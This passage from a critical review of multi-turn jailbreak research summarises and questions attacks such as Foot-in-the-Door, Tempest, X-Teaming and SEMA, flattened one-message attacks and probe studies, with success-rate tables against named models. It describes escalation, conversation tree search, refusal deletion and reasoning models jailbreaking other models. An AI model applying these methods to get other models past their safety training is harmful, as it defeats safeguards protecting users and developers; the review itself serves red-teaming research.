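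In February 2024, the month of the Contextual Interaction Attack, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) had proposed an automatic attack with the same abbreviation, FITD, in *Foot In The Door*, and cited the same psychology experiments. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues say that the earlier attack splits a refused request into smaller questions and ignores the accumulated history, while theirs relies on that history. The two attacks do differ in this way, but Crescendo already relied on the history.

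Weng and colleagues' 2025 attack succeeded on an average of 94% of JailbreakBench requests and 91% of 80 HarmBench requests across seven models, with three attempts per request and GPT-4o as judge. ActorAttack, the next-best multi-turn attack they tested, averaged 59% and 55%. They did not run Crescendo because its code wasn't public, and relied instead on Ren and colleagues' finding that ActorAttack beat it. ReNeLLM, a single-turn attack that uses a language model to rewrite the request and nest it inside another task, also beat ActorAttack, averaging 75% and 61%, so using several turns did not guarantee a higher success rate.

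In experiments that bear on their own theory, Weng and colleagues removed all the repair steps and sent only the escalating series of requests. Success fell from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B. As with ActorAttack, a prepared script accounted for much of the success, and adaptation helped more on Llama 3 8B, which was more resistant to the script alone.

In another experiment, they replayed parts of the conversation. The attack stayed effective when they removed the early requests and kept the later ones, but became much weaker when they skipped from the early requests to the last. They conclude that the harmfulness has to rise smoothly. This fits the psychology poorly, because the small first request produced the effect in Palo Alto but mattered least here. A simpler reading is that later answers contain more text close to the goal, and the target model continues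 from that text.

The transfer results also favour this reading. Weng and colleagues gave one model whole conversations, including the replies, from attacks on another. Conversations with GPT-4o mini succeeded on 85% of requests against Mistral 7B, and conversations with Llama 3.1 succeeded on 70% against GPT-4o mini. The new target had not written any of the earlier replies, although the history presented them as its own. Cheng and colleagues had found the same thing when they gave Llama 2 another model's answers.

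Weng and colleagues also report that the average harmfulness of replies rose from 2.32 to 4.23 on a five-point scale over the conversation, and infer that the model's alignment weakens as the conversation continues. But the requests became more harmful at every step, so a model whose safeguards never changed could show the same rise. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have had to also send each request without the earlier conversation.

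### Tree search over conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) runs several conversations at once, whereas GOAT and Foot-in-the-Door follow one at a time. The system was earlier called Siege. The paper's acknowledgements credit an AI system named Zochi with the hypothesis, experiments and writing, which people then checked.

Tempest treats each conversation as a branch of a tree. At every turn the attacker model writes several possible next messages for each surviving branch, and the program sends them all. A judge gives each reply a score *γ* from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The program ranks branch *b* after *t* turns by its running total,

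Γ_b(*t*) = *γ*(*r*₁) + *γ*(*r*₂) + … + *γ*(*r*ₜ),

and keeps only the highest. It also collects partial answers from all the branches and makes them available to the others, along with the tactics that produced them. Tree of Attacks with Pruning had already applied tree search to single prompts, so the step forward is to make the branches conversations.

The experiments used JailbreakBench, a GPT-4 judge, a five-turn limit and Mixtral 8x22B as the attacker model for every method. These results are for GPT-4 as the target.

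| Attack | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, one conversation | 31.7% | 6 |
| GOAT, one conversation | 46.6% | 6 |
| Tempest, one branch | 41% | not reported |
| Crescendo, ten conversations | 70.9% | 60 |
| GOAT, ten conversations | 87.9% | 60 |
| Tempest, five branches | 97% | 48.2 |

With a single branch, Tempest did slightly worse than one GOAT conversation, so almost all of its advantage came from running branches in parallel. Zhou and Arel count the five-branch search as one attempt, so they claim 97% "in a single multi-turn run" in the abstract, but the number of messages it uses is closer to that of ten GOAT conversations than of one.

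The abstract also claims that Tempest uses fewer queries than its rivals, and this comparison is uneven. The 48.2 is an average per successful attack, while 60 is the full allowance for ten conversations of six queries each. An attacker who stopped GOAT at its first success would use far fewer. If 46.6% of requests succeed in the first conversation and every other request uses the whole allowance, the average is

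0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 60 ≈ 35 queries,

and since some of the other requests would also succeed early, the true average would be lower still. Tempest reached nine percentage points more of the requests than GOAT did, which is worth something, but these figures don't show that it was cheaper.

The rates for the rival methods are also in doubt, because with 100 requests the share that succeeds within ten conversations should be a whole percentage, and 87.9% and 70.9% are not. Zhou and Arel may have averaged over repeated runs. They may also have taken GOAT's 87.9% from elsewhere, since it rounds to the 88% that Pavlova and colleagues reported against GPT-4 Turbo with a different attacker model and judge.

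### A replication on ten models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) ran Zhou and Arel's published code against ten newer models from eight companies, using the same 100 requests. DeepSeek V3.1 replaced Mixtral as the attacker model. The search for each request used up to six branches of up to five turns and stopped at the first reply that scored 10. The last column below shows Young's count of queries to the target divided by the 100 requests.

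| Target | Success rate | Queries to the target per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

Young concludes that current models remain vulnerable to adaptive multi-turn attacks. The high success rates are evidence of weak safeguards, but for several models they aren't evidence about multi-turn attacks. On Mistral Large 3, each of the 100 successful conversations contained only one message. The averages for Gemma 3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 were 1.1, 1.6 and 1.6 messages. Several of Tempest's strategies are ordinary single-message disguises, and attacks on these models usually succeeded before the conversation tree could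 grow. Young didn't test the same ten models with the plain requests or any single-turn attack, so the study can't show what the extra turns added.

The table's average number of turns, which reaches 22.7 for MiniMax M2, is the number of stored attack messages divided by 100 requests. It adds up the turns from several branches and includes requests on which the attack failed. No branch could exceed five turns, so a high average doesn't mean the conversations were long.

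DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets, so in one row of the table it filled all three roles. Young checked a random sample of 500 conversations with Llama Guard 3, which agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.537). DeepSeek alone flagged harm in 74 conversations and Llama Guard alone in 32, so Llama Guard's harm rate on this sample would be about eight points lower. Young describes DeepSeek's tendency to flag more harm as conservative, but in a study of attacks it is lenient, because it counts more attacks as successful.

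The most discussed comparison is between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 42%. Young treats this as a controlled test of extended reasoning on one architecture, and it's plausible that a model with time to reason notices where a conversation is heading. But the developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model, so the two may also differ in training. The search also put much less effort into Kimi K2 Thinking than into other resistant models. It failed on 58 requests after an average of 28 queries per request, whereas on GPT-OSS 120B it failed on only 27 and used about 80 queries per request. Tempest discards branches that get only refusals, so a model that refuses flatly may end the search early. With as many queries as GPT-OSS 120B received, the success rate on Kimi K2 Thinking would probably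 have been higher than 42%, by an unknown amount.

Young cites studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether reasoning makes a model safer, and suggests that it depends on the attack, with attacks that manipulate the visible reasoning working better against reasoning models and general attacks working worse. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment included only one pair of models.

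Young also misreports two details of the original. The replication lists GPT-4 as the original attacker model and 97% as the original result on Llama 3.1 70B, but Zhou and Arel used Mixtral 8x22B and reported 92% in their table. The second error matters a little because Young uses the original rates to judge whether the attack still works.

### Teams of agents

ActorAttack used one attacker model to choose a starting point, plan the conversation and write the messages. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divided this work among four components:

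1. A *planner* writes a varied set of plans for the goal. Each has a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the turns.
2. An *attacker* writes the messages for one plan, reading the conversation so far and the scores.
3. A *verifier* scores every reply from 1 to 5.
4. A *prompt optimizer* rewrites the message when the score falls. It uses TextGrad, a method in which a language model's written criticism plays the role that a gradient plays in ordinary training.

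If a plan runs out before the goal is reached, the planner extends it. The attack succeeds when the verifier scores any reply 5. GPT-4o is both the planner and the verifier, and the verifier's score is also the reported result, so the search can favor replies that the verifier wrongly scores as successes, as in Crescendomation. On average, the verifier agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of results and with Llama Guard 3 on 69.1%.

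The main comparison is with ActorAttack, on the HarmBench test set.

| Target | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.6% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on ActorAttack conversations | 21.4% | 91.8% |

X-Teaming's usual settings allow ten plans of seven turns, or seventy messages before rewrites, compared with ActorAttack's fifteen. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Rahman and colleagues used their largest configuration, fifty plans of ten turns, and gained 1.4 points over ActorAttack. The abstract's 96.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also comes from this configuration. Part of X-Teaming's lead must therefore come from its larger message budget, but its 45-point gain on Gemini 2.0 Flash is large enough that better plans probably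 contributed too.

Rahman and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately on the Llama 3 8B model trained against ActorAttack. Raising the number of plans from 10 to 40 raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. Raising the number of turns from 2 to 8 raised it from 19.5% to 92.7%, and 10 turns gave 87.8%. The rate was 70.7% with no rewriting, 97.6% with two rounds of rewriting, and 90.2% with three or four. All these rates are whole multiples of 1/41, so the experiments seem to have used 41 goals. The drop between 8 and 10 turns would then be two goals, which is too small to support their suggestion that long conversations dilute the context. The rise from 2 to 8 turns is far too large to be chance, but the added turns also quadrupled the number of messages and scored replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a longer conversation.

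Rahman and colleagues put more weight on the diversity of attack plans. They measured how much the plans for one goal differed, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. X-Teaming averaged 0.702 and ActorAttack 0.278. Varied plans give a tester broader coverage and make better training data, and Rahman and colleagues used them for a defence dataset. However, the measure compares wording and subject, so two plans with different personas can score as different even if they exploit the same weakness.

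The last row of the table is the most interesting evidence in these papers for something new. Training on ActorAttack conversations cut ActorAttack's success rate to 21.4% but left X-Teaming's at 91.8%, slightly above its rate on ordinary Llama 3 8B. Either X-Teaming uses weaknesses that the training didn't reach, or the training taught the model to recognise ActorAttack's style of conversation and X-Teaming found other styles by using several times as many messages. Rahman and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, attributing the model's resistance to ActorAttack to over-fitting.

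### Trained attackers

All the attackers covered so far get their skill from a prompt, but *SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker model that improves through training. The first stage teaches the model to write complete multi-turn plans in a usable format without refusing. The second rewards it based on the outcome and penalizes plans that drift from the original goal. The training uses no existing jailbreaks or hand-written strategies.

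SEMA's attacker writes every message before the conversation starts and never sees a reply:

(*q*₁, …, *q*_T) ~ *p*_θ(· | *x*),

where *x* is the goal and θ stands for the trained weights. ActorAttack at least imagines the target's replies and can revise a refused message. SEMA is closer to the Contextual Interaction Attack's prepared questions, except that training replaces the hand-written examples. Its paper reports the highest first-attempt success across its combinations of dataset, target and judge, and says that the attacks carry over to targets it didn't train on. If those results hold up, adapting to each reply matters less than the literature since Crescendo has assumed.

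The scoring is also stricter than in the systems above. The judge scores only the last reply, so a five-turn attack has one chance to succeed per attempt, as a single message does. GOAT, Tempest and X-Teaming count a success in any reply.

Rewarding only the outcome creates what reinforcement learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. If a plan succeeds, training strengthens all its messages equally, including any that made no difference. A trained attacker may keep opening with a harmless question only because successful plans happened to contain one. Tempest and X-Teaming score each reply during the search, which gives faster guidance. But this rewards replies that look closer to the goal, and those may not be the ones that made the final answer possible. To assign credit correctly, one would have to remove a turn and see whether the attack still works.

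### The method or the attacker model

Better attacker models became available while researchers were building these systems, so a new method's higher success rate may be partly due to its attacker model. Pavlova and colleagues describe GOAT's success as largely tied to the attacker model's performance. That model must be willing to write attacks and good enough at reasoning to follow long instructions.

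The strongest sign that an attacker's general ability matters comes from attacks with little added machinery. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) used reasoning models to hold multi-turn conversations with other models. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), the attackers included DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the overall success rate was 97.14%. The survey calls the result "alignment regression", meaning that more capable reasoning models are also better at undoing other models' safety training.

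This overall rate could be the share of all conversations that succeeded or, more generously, the share of goals that at least one attacker reached against at least one target. Even so, if an off-the-shelf model can plan, adapt and persuade without a separate planner or search tree, some of what the earlier systems added made up for weaker attacker models.

Young also cites a study that found a correlation of 0.51 between success and the size of the attacker model relative to the target. That accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the method could still matter a lot. But the same survey reports that some "investigator agents", which are attackers trained by reinforcement learning, jailbroke much larger models despite having only a billion parameters. Training can evidently make up for a lack of general ability, at least on the behaviours it covers.

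None of the papers above runs every method with every attacker model against the same targets, with one judge and one budget, which would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of the method from that of the attacker model. GOAT's comparison with Crescendo uses the same attacker model for both, so GOAT's lead within five turns is evidence for the method. Zhou and Arel's single-branch result points the other way, since Tempest's prompts did no better than GOAT's with the same attacker model and one line of conversation. Young changed the attacker model and the targets together, so the replication can't separate their effects either. Controlled rankings of several attacks appeared only in 2026.

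My reading of each contribution is in the last column below.

| System | Part changed | Claimed novelty | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, Pavlova and colleagues | What the attacker model knows | Combines known techniques within one conversation | Better search |
| Foot-in-the-Door, Weng and colleagues | What happens after a refusal | Psychological escalation and "self-corruption" | Better search, under a name and theory from 2024 |
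| Tempest, Zhou and Arel | Number of conversations at once | Tree search that builds on partial compliance | Better search |
| Replication of Tempest, Young | Targets and attacker model | First systematic comparison across companies | Measurement |
| X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues | Division of labour | Varied plans from cooperating agents | Better search, with an unsettled case for a new weakness |
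| *SEMA* | How the attacker model learns | Learns without jailbreak data or the target's replies | Better search, with stricter scoring |
| Reasoning models as attackers, Hagendorff and colleagues | The attacker model itself | Capable models jailbreak others by themselves | Measurement of an existing ability |

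## Tests of what the earlier turns contribute, 2025 to 2026

An attack that succeeds after several turns may not need them all. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested what the earlier turns contribute by rewriting whole conversations as single messages, recording the model's internal states as a conversation grew, deleting early messages, or reordering the messages.

### Conversations rewritten as one message

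Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, worked with the 537 successful conversations in Scale AI's human jailbreak dataset. They combined the red-teamer's messages from each conversation, without any replies, into one message. They used three fixed templates: a bulleted list, a numbered list, and a list inside a short piece of Python code. Each template told the model to answer the items in order. For a conversation of *n* turns, they compared

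*M*(*q*ₙ | *H*ₙ₋₁) with *M*(*q*\* | *H*₀),

where *q*\* contains all the messages from *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. GPT-4o scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. Ha and colleagues chose that threshold because it best matched the judgments of two human experts.

| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted | Numbered | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
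| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The abstract reports success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% and a gain of up to 17.5 points over the original conversations. These figures come from the last column, which counts a conversation as a success if any of its three flattened versions worked, so the flattened attack had three attempts and the original had one. Ha and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real attacker can't always try every format and keep the best result.

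With a single format chosen in advance, flattening raised success on Mistral 7B and lowered it by four to eight points on Llama 3 70B. On the two GPT-4o models, the result depended on the format. When only the maximum harmfulness score counted as success, ten of the twelve flattened results were lower than the original conversation's.

The three formats also tended to succeed on the same conversations. If they had succeeded independently on Llama 3 70B, the best-of-three rate would have been

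1 − (1 − 0.631)(1 − 0.626)(1 − 0.592) ≈ 94%,

but it was 70.6%. Llama 3 evidently refused some of the goals however the message was formatted.

The claim that flattened messages evade filters better also depends on the best-of-three count, by which Llama Guard 3 missed 71.0% of them. It missed 66.1% of the original conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the flattened messages in any single format.

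The first column of the table understates what a human red-teamer could do to these targets. Ha and colleagues sent the recorded messages in order to a new model, which wrote its own replies, but the messages didn't change in response. A red-teamer reading those replies would have rephrased a refused request or gone back to an earlier point. An adaptive attacker with the same number of messages would probably do better than 71.5% on GPT-4o. One message did about as well as a replay, but the experiment didn't compare it with a live conversation.

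The judging also favours the single message, because the judge read only the last reply in each original conversation, while the reply to a flattened message can answer every question in the list.

The results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who both found that a series of questions was much less effective when merged into one message without the answers. The instruction to answer in order may explain part of the difference. A model that follows it answers the early questions before it reaches the last one, and those answers replace some of the missing conversation history.

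The dataset also limits what the experiment can show about escalation, because the red-teamers used many other tactics. Ha and colleagues found that some tactics, including adding irrelevant instructions, became more effective in a single message. Others, such as asking the model to continue from its own refusal, seemed to need a conversation, since the request makes little sense before the model has refused.

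### What changes inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (July 2025) studied how a model's internal states change over a Crescendo conversation. The team, which included Russinovich and Salem, two of the three people who introduced Crescendo, used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, the defence called RR in Li and colleagues' experiment with human red-teamers.

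Circuit breakers alter a model's representations, the numerical states it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Developers keep a frozen copy of the model and train a second copy. They give both copies the same harmful requests with harmful answers, and adjust the second copy to reduce

max(0, cos(*R*, *R*′)),

where *R* is the frozen copy's representation of the harmful answer and *R*′ is the second copy's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes the second copy's representation of harmful text away from the original until the two have nothing in common by this measure. A second part of the training keeps representations of harmless text where they were. When the resulting model starts to write something harmful, its internal states no longer lead to a sensible continuation. In one of the examples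 that Bullwinkel and colleagues print, the reply to a direct harmful request breaks down into repeated words and symbols.

They then ran automated Crescendo attacks on both models with PyRIT, Microsoft's open red-teaming tool. They made 20 runs at each of ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per run. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the original model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training.

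These two figures come from different attacks, judges and budgets, but a gap of 50 points is hard to attribute to those differences alone. The 54.2% is less precise than it looks, because some runs must have been left out of the count. With 20 runs per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, and most of the reported ones aren't. The defence cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one weapons goal, but on another the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge didn't always apply their definition of success, so they ran five attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

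That analysis used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's representations. They trained it on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges, and it identified more than 99% of the tokens in new examples correctly. Next they took the final jailbroken reply *r*ₙ from each conversation and gave it to the model after only the last *k* turns:

- with *k* = 1, the model reads *q*ₙ, *r*ₙ;
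- with *k* = 2, it reads *q*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ₋₁, *q*ₙ, *r*ₙ;
- with *k* = *n*, it reads the whole conversation.

The words of *r*ₙ are the same each time, so any change in the probe's output comes from the text before them. On both models, the probe labelled a smaller share of those words harmful as *k* increased. The share fell sharply between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, with one exception among the five goals. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the goal, the probe labelled many more of the same words harmful.

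Two more experiments tested which part of the history was responsible. In one, they put the earlier exchanges, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe's output was nearly identical, so the markers that identify text as the model's own made almost no difference, and the single message generally still worked as an attack. This extends Cheng and colleagues' finding about Llama 2's behaviour to internal states. In the other, they stopped the model from using its earlier replies when it processed its final reply. For some goals, the probe then labelled more of the final reply harmful. Little changed for others, which suggests that the user's messages had most of the effect in those cases.

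Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single Crescendo message contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of the "benign" region of its representations, so it keeps complying. The internal signs of harm do fade over the conversation, which is the kind of result that would indicate a distinct weakness. But all five conversations were successful attacks, and the study includes no failed attacks or long harmless conversations for comparison. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so a longer history may produce representations unlike any in its training data, which it must still classify as harmful or harmless. The probe does classify the direct statement of the goal as harmful, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because that input is also a single exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how much the probe tracks harmfulness rather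 than some other difference.

### Replaying only the last messages

The Crescendo paper's turn-skipping test had removed the opening message from one conversation about a swear word. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, published in October 2026, did something similar to hundreds of automated attacks. They took the attacker's last *k* messages, sent them unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. If *v*ⱼ is the judge's score at turn *j* of the original attack and *ṽ*ⱼ,ₖ is the score after replaying the last *k* messages, the effective horizon is

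*H*_eff = min { *k* : *ṽ*ⱼ,ₖ ≥ *v*ⱼ − *ε* },

where *ε* is a small permitted drop in the score. In words, it is the shortest run of final messages that gets as far as the original attack did. Dividing it by *j* gives a ratio that allows comparison between attacks of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means that the replay needed every message.

Wei, Lee and Erichson measured the share of messages that successful attacks needed, using X-Teaming, which has cooperating agents, and TROJail, whose attacker model learns from the final outcome of each conversation. Two-turn attacks averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only score 0.5 or 1, so in more than half of these cases the last message was enough. Longer attacks averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. To get more five-turn successes, they ran X-Teaming on 1,500 goals, and the resulting 111 successes averaged 0.512, or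 about 2.6 messages out of five.

If the last message had always been enough, the five-turn ratio would have been 0.2, so the average doesn't support the view that the conversation was only a search for one good message. It doesn't quite show that the other 1.6 messages were necessary either, because the shortest successful replay depends partly on luck. Suppose that every replay succeeds 20% of the time, however many messages it contains, so that the history makes no difference. The chance that the first success comes with *k* messages is 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹. Among five-turn attacks where some replay succeeds, the average ratio is then

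Σ *k* · 0.2 · 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ / (5 × (1 − 0.8⁵)) ≈ 0.51,

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to 5. The same assumption gives 0.72 for two-turn attacks. Both are almost exactly the measured values for X-Teaming.

This may be a coincidence. A 20% success rate seems low for attacks that have already worked once, and it would leave about a third of the five-turn conversations with no horizon. But the example shows that the average can be near one half whether or not earlier messages contribute. Repeating each replay several times would largely resolve this, and Wei, Lee and Erichson mention repeated replays as a way to get more robust estimates. They also note that the horizon depends on the judge and on the permitted drop.

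Their main caveat is that the measurement starts from messages the attacker has already found, and the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to find them. An opening question that adds nothing to the replay could still have produced the reply that the attacker used to decide what to ask next.

Wei, Lee and Erichson also tested this idea in training. TROJail gives every message in a successful conversation equal credit, a credit-assignment problem that SEMA's approach also raises. They reduced the credit for messages before the effective horizon. Removing all of it improved the trained attacker in five of nine combinations of target and benchmark and made it worse in the other four. Keeping a small part of it improved all nine, by 6.9 points on average, although they had used one of the three benchmarks to choose how much to keep. The early messages apparently contributed something to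 learning, but less than an equal share.

A further experiment suggests that a long history can weaken an attack. The researchers gave failed X-Teaming attacks on six targets five more turns. The success rate rose by 8.8 points on average when the attack continued from the full conversation, by 10.5 points when it went back to the best-scoring turn and kept all the history before it, and by 17.4 points when it kept only the effective horizon. If a long conversation by itself weakened a model's safeguards, cutting the history should have made the attack less successful. Part of the gain may come from a larger budget, though, because finding the horizon requires replaying messages and collecting new replies.

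### Escalation against repetition

*SoK*, the systematization from August 2026, defends the view that the arrangement of a conversation matters. It sorts 45 multi-turn attacks into four overlapping categories, according to what the attacker organises:

- the content of successive messages (dialogue escalation);
- the plan behind them (strategy refinement);
- several related conversations (trajectory branching);
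- parts of the goal placed in separate sessions (session splitting).

Crescendo and GOAT belong to the first two categories, and Tempest to the second and third. Attacks split across separate sessions may exploit a distinct weakness, because no single conversation contains the harmful goal and a defence that reads whole conversations could still miss it.

The experiments in *SoK* cover only the first two categories. They test whether a multi-turn attack succeeds because of the conversation's length or number of requests, or because of how the attacker arranges the requests. The first experiment used Weng and colleagues' Foot-in-the-Door attack on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a limit of ten turns. For comparison, a second attacker repeated the original request up to ten times, rewording it slightly after each refusal.

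| Target | Direct request | Same request repeated | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added between two and six points, and escalation added far more, so the number of requests doesn't explain the success of Foot-in-the-Door. But the repeated requests presumably left a history full of refusals, while Foot-in-the-Door deletes refused messages and fills the history with answers on the subject. The two conversations therefore differ in what the model has written as well as in how they are arranged. A fairer test of length would use a conversation of the same size, with the same amount of relevant text, that doesn't become more harmful.

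The second experiment comes closer to this. It used MRCJ, an attack that asks several preparatory questions on a fixed schedule before the final request. The questions came from a collection in which each one is labeled by level of harmfulness. *SoK* compared three schedules with the same number of turns: questions of increasing harmfulness, mild questions throughout, and questions in random order. The 50 final requests came from AdvBench.

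| Target | Increasing | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

The increasing schedule was the strongest on four of the seven models and tied for strongest on the other three, though *SoK* calls it the strongest on every model. Mild questions alone succeeded on 77% of goals on average, and escalation added 12 percentage points, about three quarters of which came from Llama 3 and Gemma 2. One goal is two percentage points, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The experiment supports a real effect of escalation on some models and shows that a run of mild questions can be enough on others.

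The pace of escalation also mattered. *SoK* compared seven schedules that reached the same final level in four steps. Success rates ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. The schedule that did best on Llama 3 succeeded on only 28% of goals on Qwen2. Differences that large are unlikely to be chance, but the best schedule depends on the target model.

Another set of tests compared a fixed plan with increasingly adaptive versions of X-Teaming, all limited to seven turns. The fixed plan succeeded on 77% of goals against DeepSeek V3, 54% against GPT-4o, 47% against Llama 3.3 70B and 27% against Gemini 3.1 Flash. When a language model chose and revised the plans, the rates were 98%, 82%, 70% and 47%. This version also had several plans to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Still, the fixed plan's success rates were 57% to 79% of this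 version's, similar to the results of prepared scripts for ActorAttack and Foot-in-the-Door.

### MultiBreak and the single-turn comparison

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attacks, each two to six messages long, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Song and colleagues used fine-tuned open models to write the scripts, tested each script on four other open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of target and judge. They rewrote promising scripts that fell short, retrained the script-writing models on the successes, and repeated the process.

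Song and colleagues compared these scripts with single messages that a separate attack generator, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same goals. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised success by as much as 44.8 points. The researchers conclude that longer conversations expose weaknesses that single messages miss.

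The design favours that conclusion because the multi-turn scripts had been repeatedly selected for success, while the single messages came from a different generator without that selection. Scripts of different lengths also covered different goals, so a rising success rate might reflect differences between the goals.

A smaller experiment in the appendix avoids much of this selection. Song and colleagues took 50 requests unlike those in the benchmark and had their trained models turn each one into a conversation, without filtering the results.

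| Target | Plain request | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The multi-turn versions still did better, but by only 3 to 13 points, and the plain requests succeeded in seven, four and four of 50 cases. On the selected scripts in the main benchmark, the same three targets had given harmful answers on the first attempt 68% to 83% of the time, as judged by Llama Guard. Much of that high rate therefore seems to come from selection, though the new requests may also have been harder. Because the first column contains ordinary requests, this experiment shows that a conversation beats asking directly, but not how it compares with a good single-turn jailbreak.

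The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. For the distilled DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of first attempts as successful, while GPT-4o mini classified 26.6% as successful. Human raters agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies and with GPT-4o mini on only 13%, so GPT-4o mini seems to have missed most of the harm in this case. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini agreed with people more often than Llama Guard did. Song and colleagues' broad finding holds under either judge in most of their comparisons, but the size of any advantage depends heavily on the judge.

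### Where the findings conflict

*SoK* finds that an organised escalation matters, and Wei, Lee and Erichson find that about half of its messages can be removed. These results are compatible because the effective-horizon experiment removes messages only from the beginning and keeps the rest in order. A conversation that escalates in five steps still escalates after losing the first two. Foot-in-the-Door had also remained effective without its early requests. The probe results are consistent with this too, because the largest change usually came from adding just one turn before the last.

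Ha and colleagues' results conflict more directly with MultiBreak's. Single messages matched or beat conversations on some models in Ha and colleagues' tests, but lost to them in MultiBreak. However, Ha and colleagues' messages contained everything the attacker had said in a successful conversation, while ADV-LLM had to write its messages from the goal alone. Both results would follow if conversations are good for finding useful text and a single message can often carry that text afterwards. Llama 3 70B fits this explanation less well. All three flattened formats did worse there than the replayed conversation, even though a replay is a weak form of multi-turn attack, so the real conversation history probably contributed something on that model that a list of questions couldn't.

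Studies disagree about whether longer conversations make attacks more effective. Song and colleagues argue that more turns help, while Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the signs of harm faded as turns accumulated. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that continuing from a shorter history worked better than from a longer one. The evidence that length itself helps is the weakest here. In the unselected MultiBreak test, going from 2–6 turns to 7–10 raised success slightly on two models and lowered it on the third. Repeated requests in *SoK* gained little from ten attempts, and the probe results don't separate the effect of the number of turns from that of their content.

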